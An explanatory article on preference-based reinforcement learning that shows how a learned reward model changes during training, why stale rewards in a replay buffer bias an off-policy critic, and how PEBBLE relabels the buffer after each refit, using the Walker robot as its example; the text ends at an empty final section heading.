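# Changing learned rewards and replay relabeling in preference-based reinforcement learning

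## How an agent learns from comparisons while its reward model keeps changing

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores everything the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. For many tasks a good formula is hard to write, but almost anyone can watch two short clips of the agent and pick the better one. The preference-based method fits a neural network, called the *reward model*, to these choices and uses the network's output as the agent's reward.

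Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The survey treats it as one branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also uses ratings, corrections and other kinds of input. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. In their system, people keep supplying comparisons while the agent learns, and the reward model changes as the comparisons come in, so the quantity the agent maximises changes during training.

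### The walking robot

Walker is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It is part of the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. At each time step $t$, the simulator outputs a *state* $s_t$, which for Walker is a list of 24 numbers that includes joint positions and velocities, according to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026). The agent responds with an *action* $a_t$, which consists of six joint torques. The simulator then computes the next state $s_{t+1}$ using a rule called the environment's *dynamics*. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps, according to *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), so the simulation continues even if Walker falls over.

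A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode. People compare *segments*, which are unbroken stretches of a trajectory. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used 50-step segments on Walker, and their human judges watched one-second clips.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the benchmark's own reward for walking, which combines an upright torso with forward velocity. In preference experiments the agent never receives this reward. Experimenters use it to measure progress or to script a stand-in for the human judge. The reward also illustrates why preferences are useful. Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on the hand-written formula got maximum scores while walking on one leg, but with 200 human comparisons they got a gait that used both legs.

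What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With the value of 0.99 that Lee and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *policy* $\pi$ is the network that picks actions. Given a state, it outputs a probability distribution over torques. The *critic*, or Q-function, is a second network whose output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards.

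### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model is a third network, $\hat r_\psi(s,a)$, with weights $\psi$. In the basic version, its output depends only on the current state and action, which makes it *Markovian* (a model with memory would also carry a hidden state from step to step). Its training data consist only of comparisons between segments, with no correct rewards for single steps, so the method needs an assumption that links rewards to choices.

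Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over each segment. The probability that a judge prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is then

$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^0_t, a^0_t)}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Suppose the reward model gives one Walker segment a total of 12 and another a total of 10. The formula predicts that a judge will pick the first with probability 0.88. Over 50 steps, the gap of 2 averages only 0.04 per step, so small differences in per-step reward can produce confident predictions.

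Fitting the reward model means adjusting $\psi$ until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal D$ of comparisons:

$$\mathcal L(\psi) = -\,\mathbb E_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,y \log P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] + (1-y)\log P_\psi[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1]\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the judge chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the judge chose $\sigma^0$, and one half for a tie. In the example above, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the judge agrees with the prediction and 2.13 if the judge disagrees. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

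Only the difference between the two totals enters the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every step doesn't change any predicted probability when the segments are of equal length. Two fits can therefore agree on every comparison in the dataset and still give different rewards for the same step. The comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on it.

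The method needs few labels. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, although training was less stable. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. The Bradley-Terry formula is still in use. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which proposes an alternative, classifies the vast majority of earlier methods as Bradley-Terry methods, and *PrefO2O* (2026) fits its reward model with the same probability and loss.

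### On-policy and off-policy learning

Once the reward model exists, any reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle use it to train the policy. These algorithms fall into two families based on which experience they can learn from.

An *on-policy* algorithm, such as the widely used PPO and TRPO, learns only from experience collected by the current policy. Each update changes the policy slightly, so the algorithm discards the old experience and collects more. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. It stores this experience in a large *replay buffer* as *transitions* $(s, a, r, s')$, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. For every update, it draws a random batch from the buffer. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm can use each transition many times, and random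 batches break up the strong correlation between neighbouring steps, which makes training steadier.

The saving matters most when experience is hard to collect. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that common on-policy algorithms need new samples for nearly every update. They used their off-policy algorithm to train a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps.

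An agent can reuse old transitions because each one records a fact about the environment. If Walker applied certain torques in a certain posture and fell forward, that remains true whichever policy chose the torques. In any simulator with fixed dynamics, $s$, $a$ and $s'$ therefore remain valid, but $r$ does so only if the reward function is fixed as well.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) noted that the learned reward may be non-stationary, so they chose on-policy algorithms, TRPO for the robots and A2C for Atari. They still had to adjust TRPO's bonus for random behaviour, because the algorithm can explore too little when the reward is changing. On-policy preference learning is still in use. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone this way with PPO. On Walker, with 1,000 scripted comparisons, their method reached a best average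 score of 815, compared with 719 for a standard preference-based PPO and 931 for PPO on the true reward.

### Soft actor-critic and the Bellman target

Haarnoja and colleagues developed soft actor-critic (SAC), which Lee and colleagues adopted for preference learning. SAC trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic, using data from a replay buffer.

The critic cannot wait for an episode to finish and then look up the true return, because the buffer holds single steps. It relies on a consistency condition instead: the value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. For a stored transition $(s,a,r,s')$ this gives the *Bellman target*

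$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

Here $y$ is the number the critic tries to match, not the preference label. Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $y$ by reducing the squared difference between them. If the stored reward is 0.6 and the critic's estimate for the next step is 50, the target is $0.6 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50.1$. The next action $a'$ comes from the current policy even when the transition is old, so the critic can use old experience to evaluate the current policy. The reward $r$, however, comes out of the buffer as stored.

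SAC adds a term that pays the agent for keeping its behaviour varied, which helps exploration. The full target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\big[\,Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\,\big],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. The actor, in turn, learns to favour actions with a high critic value while staying as random as $\alpha$ encourages it to be. It has no other access to the reward: everything it learns about which torques are good comes through the critic. In practice SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single one tends to be too optimistic.

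As a further safeguard, the target uses a separate set of weights, marked by the bar in $Q_{\bar\theta}$. The target contains the critic's own estimate, which is called bootstrapping, so with a single set of weights, every update to the critic would also move the target. Murphy describes how combining bootstrapping, function approximation (such as a neural network) and off-policy data can make values diverge. In the textbook example, which has seven states and zero reward everywhere, the correct values are all zero, but the weights grow without limit. SAC combines all three, so it would face this risk even if the reward function never changed.

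The remedy is a *target network*, a second copy of the critic whose weights $\bar\theta$ follow the critic's weights $\theta$ slowly:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\bar\theta$$

Lee and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.005. At that rate, the target network needs about 140 updates to close half the distance to a fixed critic. It smooths only the bootstrapped part of the target and leaves the reward term unchanged.

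### The loop

Put together, the training of Walker runs in a cycle:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the transitions go into the replay buffer with rewards from the current reward model.
2. A judge compares pairs of segments from this experience.
3. The reward model is fitted again, on all comparisons so far.
4. The actor and critic train on batches from the buffer, and the cycle starts over.

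Steps 2 and 3 together make up a *feedback session*. Lee and colleagues held one every 20,000 steps, or 20 Walker episodes. Their budget of 1,400 comparisons, at 140 per session, allowed ten sessions. A *reward version* is the reward model between two consecutive updates, so a training run goes through about ten of them. Christiano and colleagues ran the same processes in parallel, without fixed sessions, and asked for labels less often as training went on.

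*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model instead of a human to supply the labels for a simulated robot arm, but still alternates between fitting the reward model and training a SAC policy.

The reward model needs refitting because, as the agent improves, it reaches behaviour that no one has yet judged. For example, comparisons of a Walker thrashing on the floor contain almost no information about whether a long stride is better than a shuffle, so the reward model can only extrapolate. Christiano and colleagues got bizarre behaviour when they fitted reward models to early comparisons alone.

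### What "non-stationary" means here

Write $\psi_k$ for the reward model's weights after the $k$-th feedback session. The learned reward is *non-stationary* if a refit during policy training changes the reward of at least one state and action, that is, if

$$\hat r_{\psi_{k+1}}(s,a) \neq \hat r_{\psi_k}(s,a) \quad \text{for some } (s,a) \text{ and some } k.$$

An added constant counts as a change by this definition, even though it would not alter which policy is best in episodes of fixed length. Kaufmann and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a stationary reward function, an assumption that periodic updates of the reward model violate. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026) also gives "non-stationarity in rewards" as the reason for recomputing its stored rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues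 report that Ibarz and colleagues already used this remedy in 2018, three years before PEBBLE made it central to its algorithm.

The learned reward can change while the judge's preferences, which are not part of the definition, stay fixed. Most of Lee and colleagues' experiments used a scripted judge that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. The learned reward still changed at every session because the model had more data to fit. A person who changes their mind poses a different problem, because their old comparisons are out of date and refitting on the whole dataset mixes their old preferences with their new ones.

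Changing the reward model is different from changing the dynamics. If one of Walker's legs became heavier halfway through training, the same torques in the same posture would lead to a different next state, and the stored $s'$ would be wrong. A new version of the reward model doesn't affect $s'$. Similarly, Walker's standing, walking and running tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term "non-stationary environment" in this setting, but they count the reward as part of the environment.

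An agent's data shift even when its reward is fixed. Walker's buffer fills with falls early in training and with steps later. Christiano and colleagues call this the "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", and it happens in all reinforcement learning. Under a fixed reward, every stored $r$ remains correct, and only the mix of situations in the buffer lags behind the current policy. In preference-based training, changes in behaviour and changes in the reward drive each other. New behaviour calls for new comparisons, refitting the reward model on them changes the reward, and the changed reward then changes the policy's behaviour again.

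## Why old rewards in the buffer destabilise learning

Lee and colleagues attribute the instability of off-policy preference learning to the many *stale rewards* in the buffer, which are stored rewards computed by earlier versions of the learned reward function. The harm is easiest to see in tabular Q-learning, a simple off-policy method without a separate actor. Its critic is a table with one entry for each state-action pair.

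### What a mixed buffer converges to

Q-learning draws a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ from the buffer and moves one entry of the table a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its Bellman target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Suppose the buffer holds $n(s,a)$ copies of a pair, and version $k$ computed the reward in $n_k(s,a)$ of them. For the moment, nothing new comes in. Each copy is equally likely to come up, so over many draws the reward part of the target averages out to

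$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_k w_k(s,a)\,\hat r_{\psi_k}(s,a), \qquad w_k(s,a) = \frac{n_k(s,a)}{n(s,a)}.$$

The entries stop drifting once each equals its average target, which means $Q$ solves the Bellman equation for the reward $\bar r$. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proves that Q-learning on a fixed buffer converges to the optimal values of a substitute problem whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the buffer. The same argument applies to rewards. Szlak and Shamir (2021) note in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* that the expected reward in a replay step is the mean of the stored rewards.

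In Szlak and Shamir's setting, the rewards are noisy but come from a fixed distribution, so a bigger buffer brings the stored mean closer to the true value. Averaging doesn't remove the error in stale rewards, because adding more rewards from an old version of the reward model only moves the mean closer to that version's value.

The weights $w_k$ also differ from pair to pair because the agent visited them at different times, so $\bar r$ can rank two actions in an order that no version of the reward gives. Suppose actions A and B lead from the same state to the same next state, and the agent tried A mostly before a refit and B mostly after it.

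| Action | Reward, version 1 | Reward, version 2 | Copies from version 1 | Copies from version 2 | Average in buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 9 | 0.77 |

Both versions rate A above B by 0.1. Q-learning on this buffer settles on B.

Walker's states are continuous, so the same state-action pair almost never recurs. The averaging still happens, because a neural critic trained on squared error fits the mean of its targets, and updating its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. Stale rewards in one posture therefore also affect the values of similar postures.

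So far we have assumed a fixed buffer, which gives a wrong but stable result. In a real run the agent keeps adding transitions, which changes the weights $w_k$. The effective reward $\bar r$ therefore drifts even between feedback sessions, when the reward model is constant. Rewards from the current model are also slow to make up most of the buffer. Lee and colleagues refitted the reward model every 20,000 steps. If nothing leaves the buffer, only a tenth of the data collected since the first session carries current rewards at the end of the tenth interval, and none of it does right after a refit.

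### How large the error can get

Let $\hat r$ be the current version and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $\bar r$ and $\hat r$ over all states and actions. Call the two sets of optimal values $\bar Q$ and $\hat Q$, and the largest gap between them $D$. Both satisfy a Bellman equation with the same dynamics, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$|\bar Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)| \;\le\; |\bar r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)| + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Big|\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a') - \max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big|.$$

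The last term needs one fact about maxima, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out: the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the functions do at their worst point. In its numerical example, the lists (3, 5) and (4.5, 4) differ by up to 1.5, but their maxima differ by only 0.5. The right-hand side is therefore at most $\delta + \gamma D$. This holds for every pair, including the one with the largest gap, so $D \le \delta + \gamma D$, or

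$$D \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves that if two problems differ only in their costs, their optimal values differ by at most the largest difference in cost divided by one minus the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, an error in the reward can therefore grow a hundredfold in the values. The error grows through bootstrapping, because each target includes the error in the next step's estimate, which includes the error of the step after that.

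The discrepancy $\delta$ is also an average, so it never exceeds the largest gap between the current version and any version in the buffer. If nine tenths of the copies are stale and each is off by 0.1 in the same direction, $\delta$ is 0.09 and the values can be off by 9.

Wrong values matter only if they change behaviour. Switching from one reward to the other changes the return of any given policy by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy for $\bar r$ falls short of the best policy for $\hat r$ by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ when both are evaluated under $\hat r$. The loss can also be zero. Csáji and Monostori cite a theorem that in a finite problem, acting greedily on the estimated values is still optimal once their error falls below some threshold. This theorem is less useful for Walker, because its torques are continuous and there is always another action almost as good as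 the best one.

### Why a refit can move every reward at once

Even a well-behaved reward model can produce a discrepancy of 0.1 in every state, because the training method permits it. When segments are equally long, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so a refit can shift all rewards up or down by the same amount without changing any predicted preference.

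More comparisons of the same kind don't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data, noisy Bradley-Terry comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition if the segments may have any length, including zero. Comparing one step with no steps shows whether that step's reward is above or below zero. But that is a very odd comparison to ask a person to make, and researchers usually show two clips of equal length instead.

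*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry scores are determined up to one shared constant only when the comparisons connect all the items, and that a learned model can meaningfully compare only items that similar training comparisons connect. Suppose judges have compared clips of Walker on the floor with each other, and clips of Walker upright with each other, but never a floor clip with an upright one. Each group's scores can then shift by a separate constant. A neural network will still output some difference between the groups, but that difference comes from how it generalises.

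In practice, the constant added to the learned reward depends on the starting weights, the optimiser's path and any penalty on large weights. If the network's last layer is linear, the loss has zero gradient for the final bias term because the two segments' contributions cancel. Changes to the other weights can still raise or lower the average output, and the preference data don't correct this shift. Lee and colleagues initialise the reward model once and continue training it at each session, which probably causes less drift than reinitialising it each time would.

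### The age of a transition as a false reward

Suppose a refit adds 0.1 to every reward and changes nothing else. At a discount of 0.99 the return of every policy rises by

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10.$$

If a refit added 0.1 to every predicted reward and the stored rewards changed to match, the ranking of policies would stay the same, although the critic would need time to adjust. In a mixed buffer, only the new transitions carry the extra 0.1. If $w(s,a)$ is the share of a state-action pair's copies collected after the refit, the effective reward is the old reward plus $0.1\,w(s,a)$, so the agent earns a bonus for returning to pairs it has visited recently.

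Two gaits can be equally good under both versions of the reward, while one passes only through states that Walker visited before the refit and the other only through states it visited afterwards. The rewards stored in the buffer then make the second gait's return appear 10 higher. Lee and colleagues' rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no return can exceed 100, and this false difference is a tenth of that maximum.

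A downward shift of 0.1 instead makes the early states look better by up to 10. In Walker, these are mostly states where the agent is thrashing on the floor.

The error should last longer after an upward shift in reward than after a downward one. After a downward shift, the policy returns to the early states and collects new transitions there with the lower, current reward. The false bonus shrinks as these accumulate, though if the buffer holds 900 old copies of a state-action pair, halving the bonus takes 900 new ones. After an upward shift, the policy avoids the early states and so collects no new transitions there to correct the error. The penalty stays until the old transitions drop out of the buffer or exploration happens to lead back to those states.

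*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes a similar asymmetry under a reward that is fixed from the start. Adding a positive constant to that reward has the same effect as starting the critic's estimates too low. Untried actions then look worse than they are, so the policy doesn't select them. This conservatism can be useful when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, but in preference-based learning it would result from an arbitrary change in the reward model.

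### When episodes vary in length

Unlike Walker's episodes, those in many other tasks end when the agent reaches a goal or falls over, and then a shift can change which policy is best even if every stored reward is current. With $T$ steps left, a shift of $c$ per step adds

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that comes to 0.96 for an episode with 10 steps left and 6.3 for one with 100. The shift pays the agent 5.4 for surviving the extra 90 steps, whatever it does in them. A negative shift would pay it to finish early.

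*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a grid world that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so it should get there as quickly as possible. If the reward is raised to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, yet both reward functions predict identical preferences between segments of equal length. In the paper's experiments with such tasks, the usual kind of reward model performed very badly without a workaround.

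Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem partly explains why experimenters so often fix the length of episodes. Christiano and colleagues also did this in 2017, but gave a different reason. If an episode ends when the robot falls, the agent can learn from the ending that falling is bad, and they wanted it to learn such things only from the comparisons. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

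### Scale, normalisation and bounds

The scale of the rewards can drift as well as their level. Skalse and colleagues show that if judges never make mistakes, doubling every reward leaves their choices unchanged. If judges err more often on close calls, their error rate reveals the scale by indicating how close those calls are. But the scripted judge in most of Lee and colleagues' experiments makes no mistakes. If the reward model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling its output raises a gap of 2 between segment totals to 4, and the loss on that comparison falls from 0.13 to 0.02. Doubling again lowers it further. The loss has no minimum at any finite scale, so how far the scale grows depends on how long training runs and what restrains it.

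Christiano and colleagues limited growth in the scale of the learned reward with a penalty on large weights, which they tuned to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In a buffer that mixes rewards from old and new versions of the reward model, growth in scale has a less regular effect than a shift. If the new version's outputs are twice as large, the old rewards are half the size they should be, so good steps look less good and steps with negative rewards look less bad. In SAC, larger rewards also reduce the relative weight of the bonus for varied behaviour at a given temperature.

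Christiano and colleagues' normalisation, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the robots and 0.05 on Atari, deals with both kinds of drift if the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ come from the same experience each time. Turn every reward $r$ into $br + c$, with $b$ positive, and the mean becomes $bm + c$ and the standard deviation $bs$, so

$$\frac{(br + c) - (bm + c)}{bs} = \frac{r - m}{s}.$$

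Normalising rewards with statistics from recent behaviour can change them even when the reward model stays the same, because the agent's experience changes. For example, if the average raw reward in Walker rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as the agent learns, with a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout, the normalised reward for a step with a raw reward of 0.6 falls from +2 to 0. Normalisation can therefore create the shift it is meant to remove. It also leaves old values in the buffer unless they are recomputed. In tasks of variable length, setting the mean to zero is another arbitrary choice about whether surviving longer increases the agent's return.

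Lee and colleagues instead bounded the reward by passing the network's output through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The scale can't grow without limit, and no two versions of the reward can differ by more than 2 on any step. That guarantee is weak, because the error bound above then allows the values to be off by 200, the full distance between the lowest and highest possible returns. The reward still has ample room to drift within the range. The total rewards of two 50-step segments can differ by as much as 100, while a gap of 2 is enough to predict with probability 0.88 that one segment is preferred. Rewards between 0 and 0.5 can all rise by 0.1 without reaching the limit.

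A refit also changes rewards for a good reason, because the new comparisons contain information the old ones lacked. If judges have just shown that they prefer a long stride to a shuffle, the stride's reward should rise relative to the shuffle's. Normalising or bounding the rewards does not remove that change, and should not, but the change still makes the stored rewards stale.

### Discarding the old data

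An agent that keeps no old experience has no stale rewards. This is a good argument for the two on-policy algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used. Both are policy-gradient methods, and the paper cited only the earlier success of such methods on problems with changing rewards. If the reward model doesn't change while the agent collects a batch, the same version computes every reward in it, so $\bar r$ equals $\hat r$ and the mixed-buffer error is zero.

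A second argument favours them. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely in proportion to its *advantage*, the amount by which the return after it exceeds what the agent's value function predicted for that state. Refitting the reward model makes those predictions out of date, but an error that is the same for every action in a state cancels out of the expected update because the action probabilities must add up to 1. If the agent measures the full return instead of estimating part of it with the value function, an outdated value function adds noise to the update without biasing it.

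The algorithms that Christiano and colleagues ran don't measure returns in full. Their Atari agent used A2C, which adds up five actual rewards and then relies on the value function for everything that follows. Take a discount of 0.99 and a refit that adds 0.1 per step to striding and nothing to shuffling. The advantage of striding for ever should grow by 10. The first five rewards contribute 0.49 of that. The other 9.5 must come through the value function, which has yet to learn that anything has changed, so the updates continue to favour whatever the old version rewarded. (A shift of 0.1 everywhere would do no such harm, since it affects all actions alike.)

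The policy also carries over when the learned reward changes. If training on the old reward has made the policy nearly deterministic, it seldom takes the actions that score well under the new one. To address this, Christiano and colleagues added a bonus for random behaviour, set to 0.01 on all but one of the robot tasks.

A changing reward disrupts on-policy learning too, but less than it disrupts learning from a buffer whose old rewards haven't been relabeled. The on-policy value function trains only on current rewards, so each new batch reduces the error left by the change. A critic trained on a mix of old and new rewards can converge completely to the wrong values.

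On-policy learning needs a lot of experience. Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents trained for 50 million steps per game. Lee and colleagues argue that this need for data also wastes human effort. To test this, they reimplemented the 2017 method with PPO. On three locomotion tasks, including Walker, their own off-policy method, given 1,400 comparisons, matched SAC trained on the true reward. The PPO version received up to 2,100 comparisons and still fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm accounts for the general difference between SAC and PPO, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reusing data, because Lee and colleagues' method also began with a phase of unsupervised exploration. When they added this phase to the PPO version, it improved on two of the three tasks.

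Discarding a batch also throws away transitions that are still usable, because only their rewards go out of date. Lee and colleagues kept them and recomputed the rewards.

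## How PEBBLE relabels the replay buffer

Lee and colleagues called their algorithm PEBBLE, a loose acronym for unsupervised pre-training and preference-based learning via relabeling experience. It runs soft actor-critic with that algorithm's original settings, but adds a period of exploration before the judge makes the first comparison. It also overwrites all the rewards in the replay buffer after every refit of the reward model.

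### Exploring before the first comparison

Comparisons of an untrained Walker thrashing on the floor contain little information about walking, so PEBBLE explores for its first 10,000 steps, or ten Walker episodes, before collecting any comparisons. During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.

The aim is a high *state entropy*, $\mathcal H(s) = -\mathbb E[\log p(s)]$, where $p(s)$ is the density of the agent's visits around state $s$. The entropy is high when the visits spread over many different states. The agent has no formula for $p(s)$, but distances between stored states give an estimate. Let $d_k(s)$ be the distance from $s$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the $N$ states in the buffer. A ball of that radius around $s$ contains $k$ of the $N$ states, so the density there is roughly $k/N$ divided by the ball's volume. The volume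 grows in proportion to $d_k(s)^q$, where $q$ is the number of dimensions, 24 for Walker. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log p(s) \approx q \log d_k(s) + \text{constant},$$

with the same constant for every state. Lee and colleagues drop the constant and the factor $q$, which leaves the exploration reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log d_k(s).$$

A posture at a distance of 2 from its $k$-th neighbour gets a reward of 0.69, and one at a distance of 0.5 gets −0.69. PEBBLE then divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, and SAC trains on the result. The phase passes on a buffer of varied transitions and a policy that moves in varied ways, but not the critic.

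The exploration reward is also non-stationary. As the buffer fills, a state's nearest neighbours can only get closer, so a posture that was unusual at step 500 may be ordinary by step 5,000. Lee and colleagues' pseudocode keeps the reward computed when the state was collected, so these rewards also become outdated, although only for 10,000 steps. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses the same kind of exploration but measures the distances within each batch when it draws the batch, so it doesn't store old values.

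### A feedback session

After exploration, PEBBLE runs the training cycle described earlier and adds a relabeling step. Every $K$ steps, the judge compares $M$ pairs of segments from the buffer, and PEBBLE refits the reward model. It then replaces the stored reward $r$ of every transition in the buffer with $\hat r_\psi(s,a)$. On Walker, $K$ is 20,000 and $M$ is 140. Between feedback sessions, SAC trains on random batches of 1,024 transitions.

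By default, PEBBLE selects pairs by drawing a large batch of candidates and keeping those where the predicted preference has the highest entropy, meaning that the reward model's prediction is closest to even odds. A pair with a predicted probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.37 for a pair at 0.88. This method is meant to find comparisons that are likely to change the reward model. It probably also makes stale rewards a bigger problem, because better queries change the rewards more in each session. On Quadruped, a four-legged simulated robot, choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random, but on Walker it made no difference.

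The reward model is an *ensemble* of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units, fitted to the same comparisons. Averaging their outputs, the usual practice, reduces the effect of any single network's errors. Lee and colleagues adopted the ensemble to make reward learning more stable. Their other query-selection method also uses it to find pairs on which the three networks disagree.

PEBBLE relabels the buffer after refitting the reward model and before the next critic update, and it labels new transitions with the same reward version. Every reward in the buffer therefore comes from the current version whenever the critic trains. This makes the average reward $\bar r$ for any state-action pair equal to the current reward $\hat r$, so the discrepancy $\delta$ in the error bound is zero. In the earlier example of actions A and B, all ten copies of A now have reward 0.9 and all ten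 copies of B have reward 0.8, so Q-learning settles on A instead of B.

The first relabeling also removes the exploration rewards, so the 10,000 transitions that had been rewarded for novelty become ordinary training data for the task. Without it, the critic would train on a mix of rewards for novelty and rewards for walking. Lee and colleagues point out that their PPO version can't benefit in this way because it discards old transitions.

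### Why the rewards can be replaced

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is something the agent observed, like the score in a game, so overwriting it would usually corrupt the data. In preference-based learning, the environment supplies no reward, and the stored $r$ is a network's output at $(s,a)$. The buffer still contains $s$ and $a$, so running the new network on them gives exactly the reward that the agent would store if it took the same action in the same state now. The rest of the transition stays valid because it records facts about the environment. Old versions of the reward can still affect the Bellman target, but only through the critic's estimates, which it learned before the refit.

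Relabeling changes only the rewards derived from the judge's labels. The labels themselves stay the same, and so does the mix of behaviour in the buffer. If 60% of the transitions show Walker on the floor before relabeling, 60% still do afterwards.

To relabel a transition, the buffer must contain everything that the reward model takes as input. If the reward model scores images, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the buffer must store a rendered frame with every transition, even if the policy doesn't use it. The reward must also depend on that step alone, as it does with a Markovian reward model but not with one that has memory.

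### The evidence that relabeling helps

Lee and colleagues got the same result against the PPO version of the 2017 method on manipulation tasks as on locomotion. They used six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open doors and press buttons. On all six, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. Each result averages ten runs with the scripted judge.

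These results don't isolate relabeling either, because the two methods also differ in their pre-training and their way of choosing queries.

Lee and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. On Quadruped-walk with 1,400 comparisons, they added relabeling and then pre-training, again with ten runs each. Relabeling improved performance significantly. Adding pre-training made learning faster and raised final performance. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't state the size of the gain in the text.

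This is the paper's only isolated test of relabeling, and it covers one task, Quadruped, which may favour relabeling. Lee and colleagues asked for 70 comparisons per session instead of 140, so the same total number of comparisons was spread over 20 sessions rather than 10. Without relabeling, the agent's replay buffer would have accumulated rewards from about twice as many versions of the reward model as on Walker. Relabeling should also help on other tasks, since the argument about mixed buffers doesn't depend on the robot, but the size of the effect may differ.

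*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) partly tests relabeling on Walker-walk. Its method, SDP, starts training with transitions from poor behaviour, all given a reward of zero. The reward model normally relabels these transitions along with all the others after each update. When the experimenters instead kept the rewards at zero for the whole run, performance suffered. They think the bias from the false zeros never went away.

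The test supports relabeling on a second task, but under different conditions. The judge gave scalar scores instead of comparisons. The frozen rewards were also arbitrary zeros from the start, whereas stale rewards in PEBBLE come from an earlier reward model that was at least partly right, so the zeros may well harm training more.

### What relabeling costs

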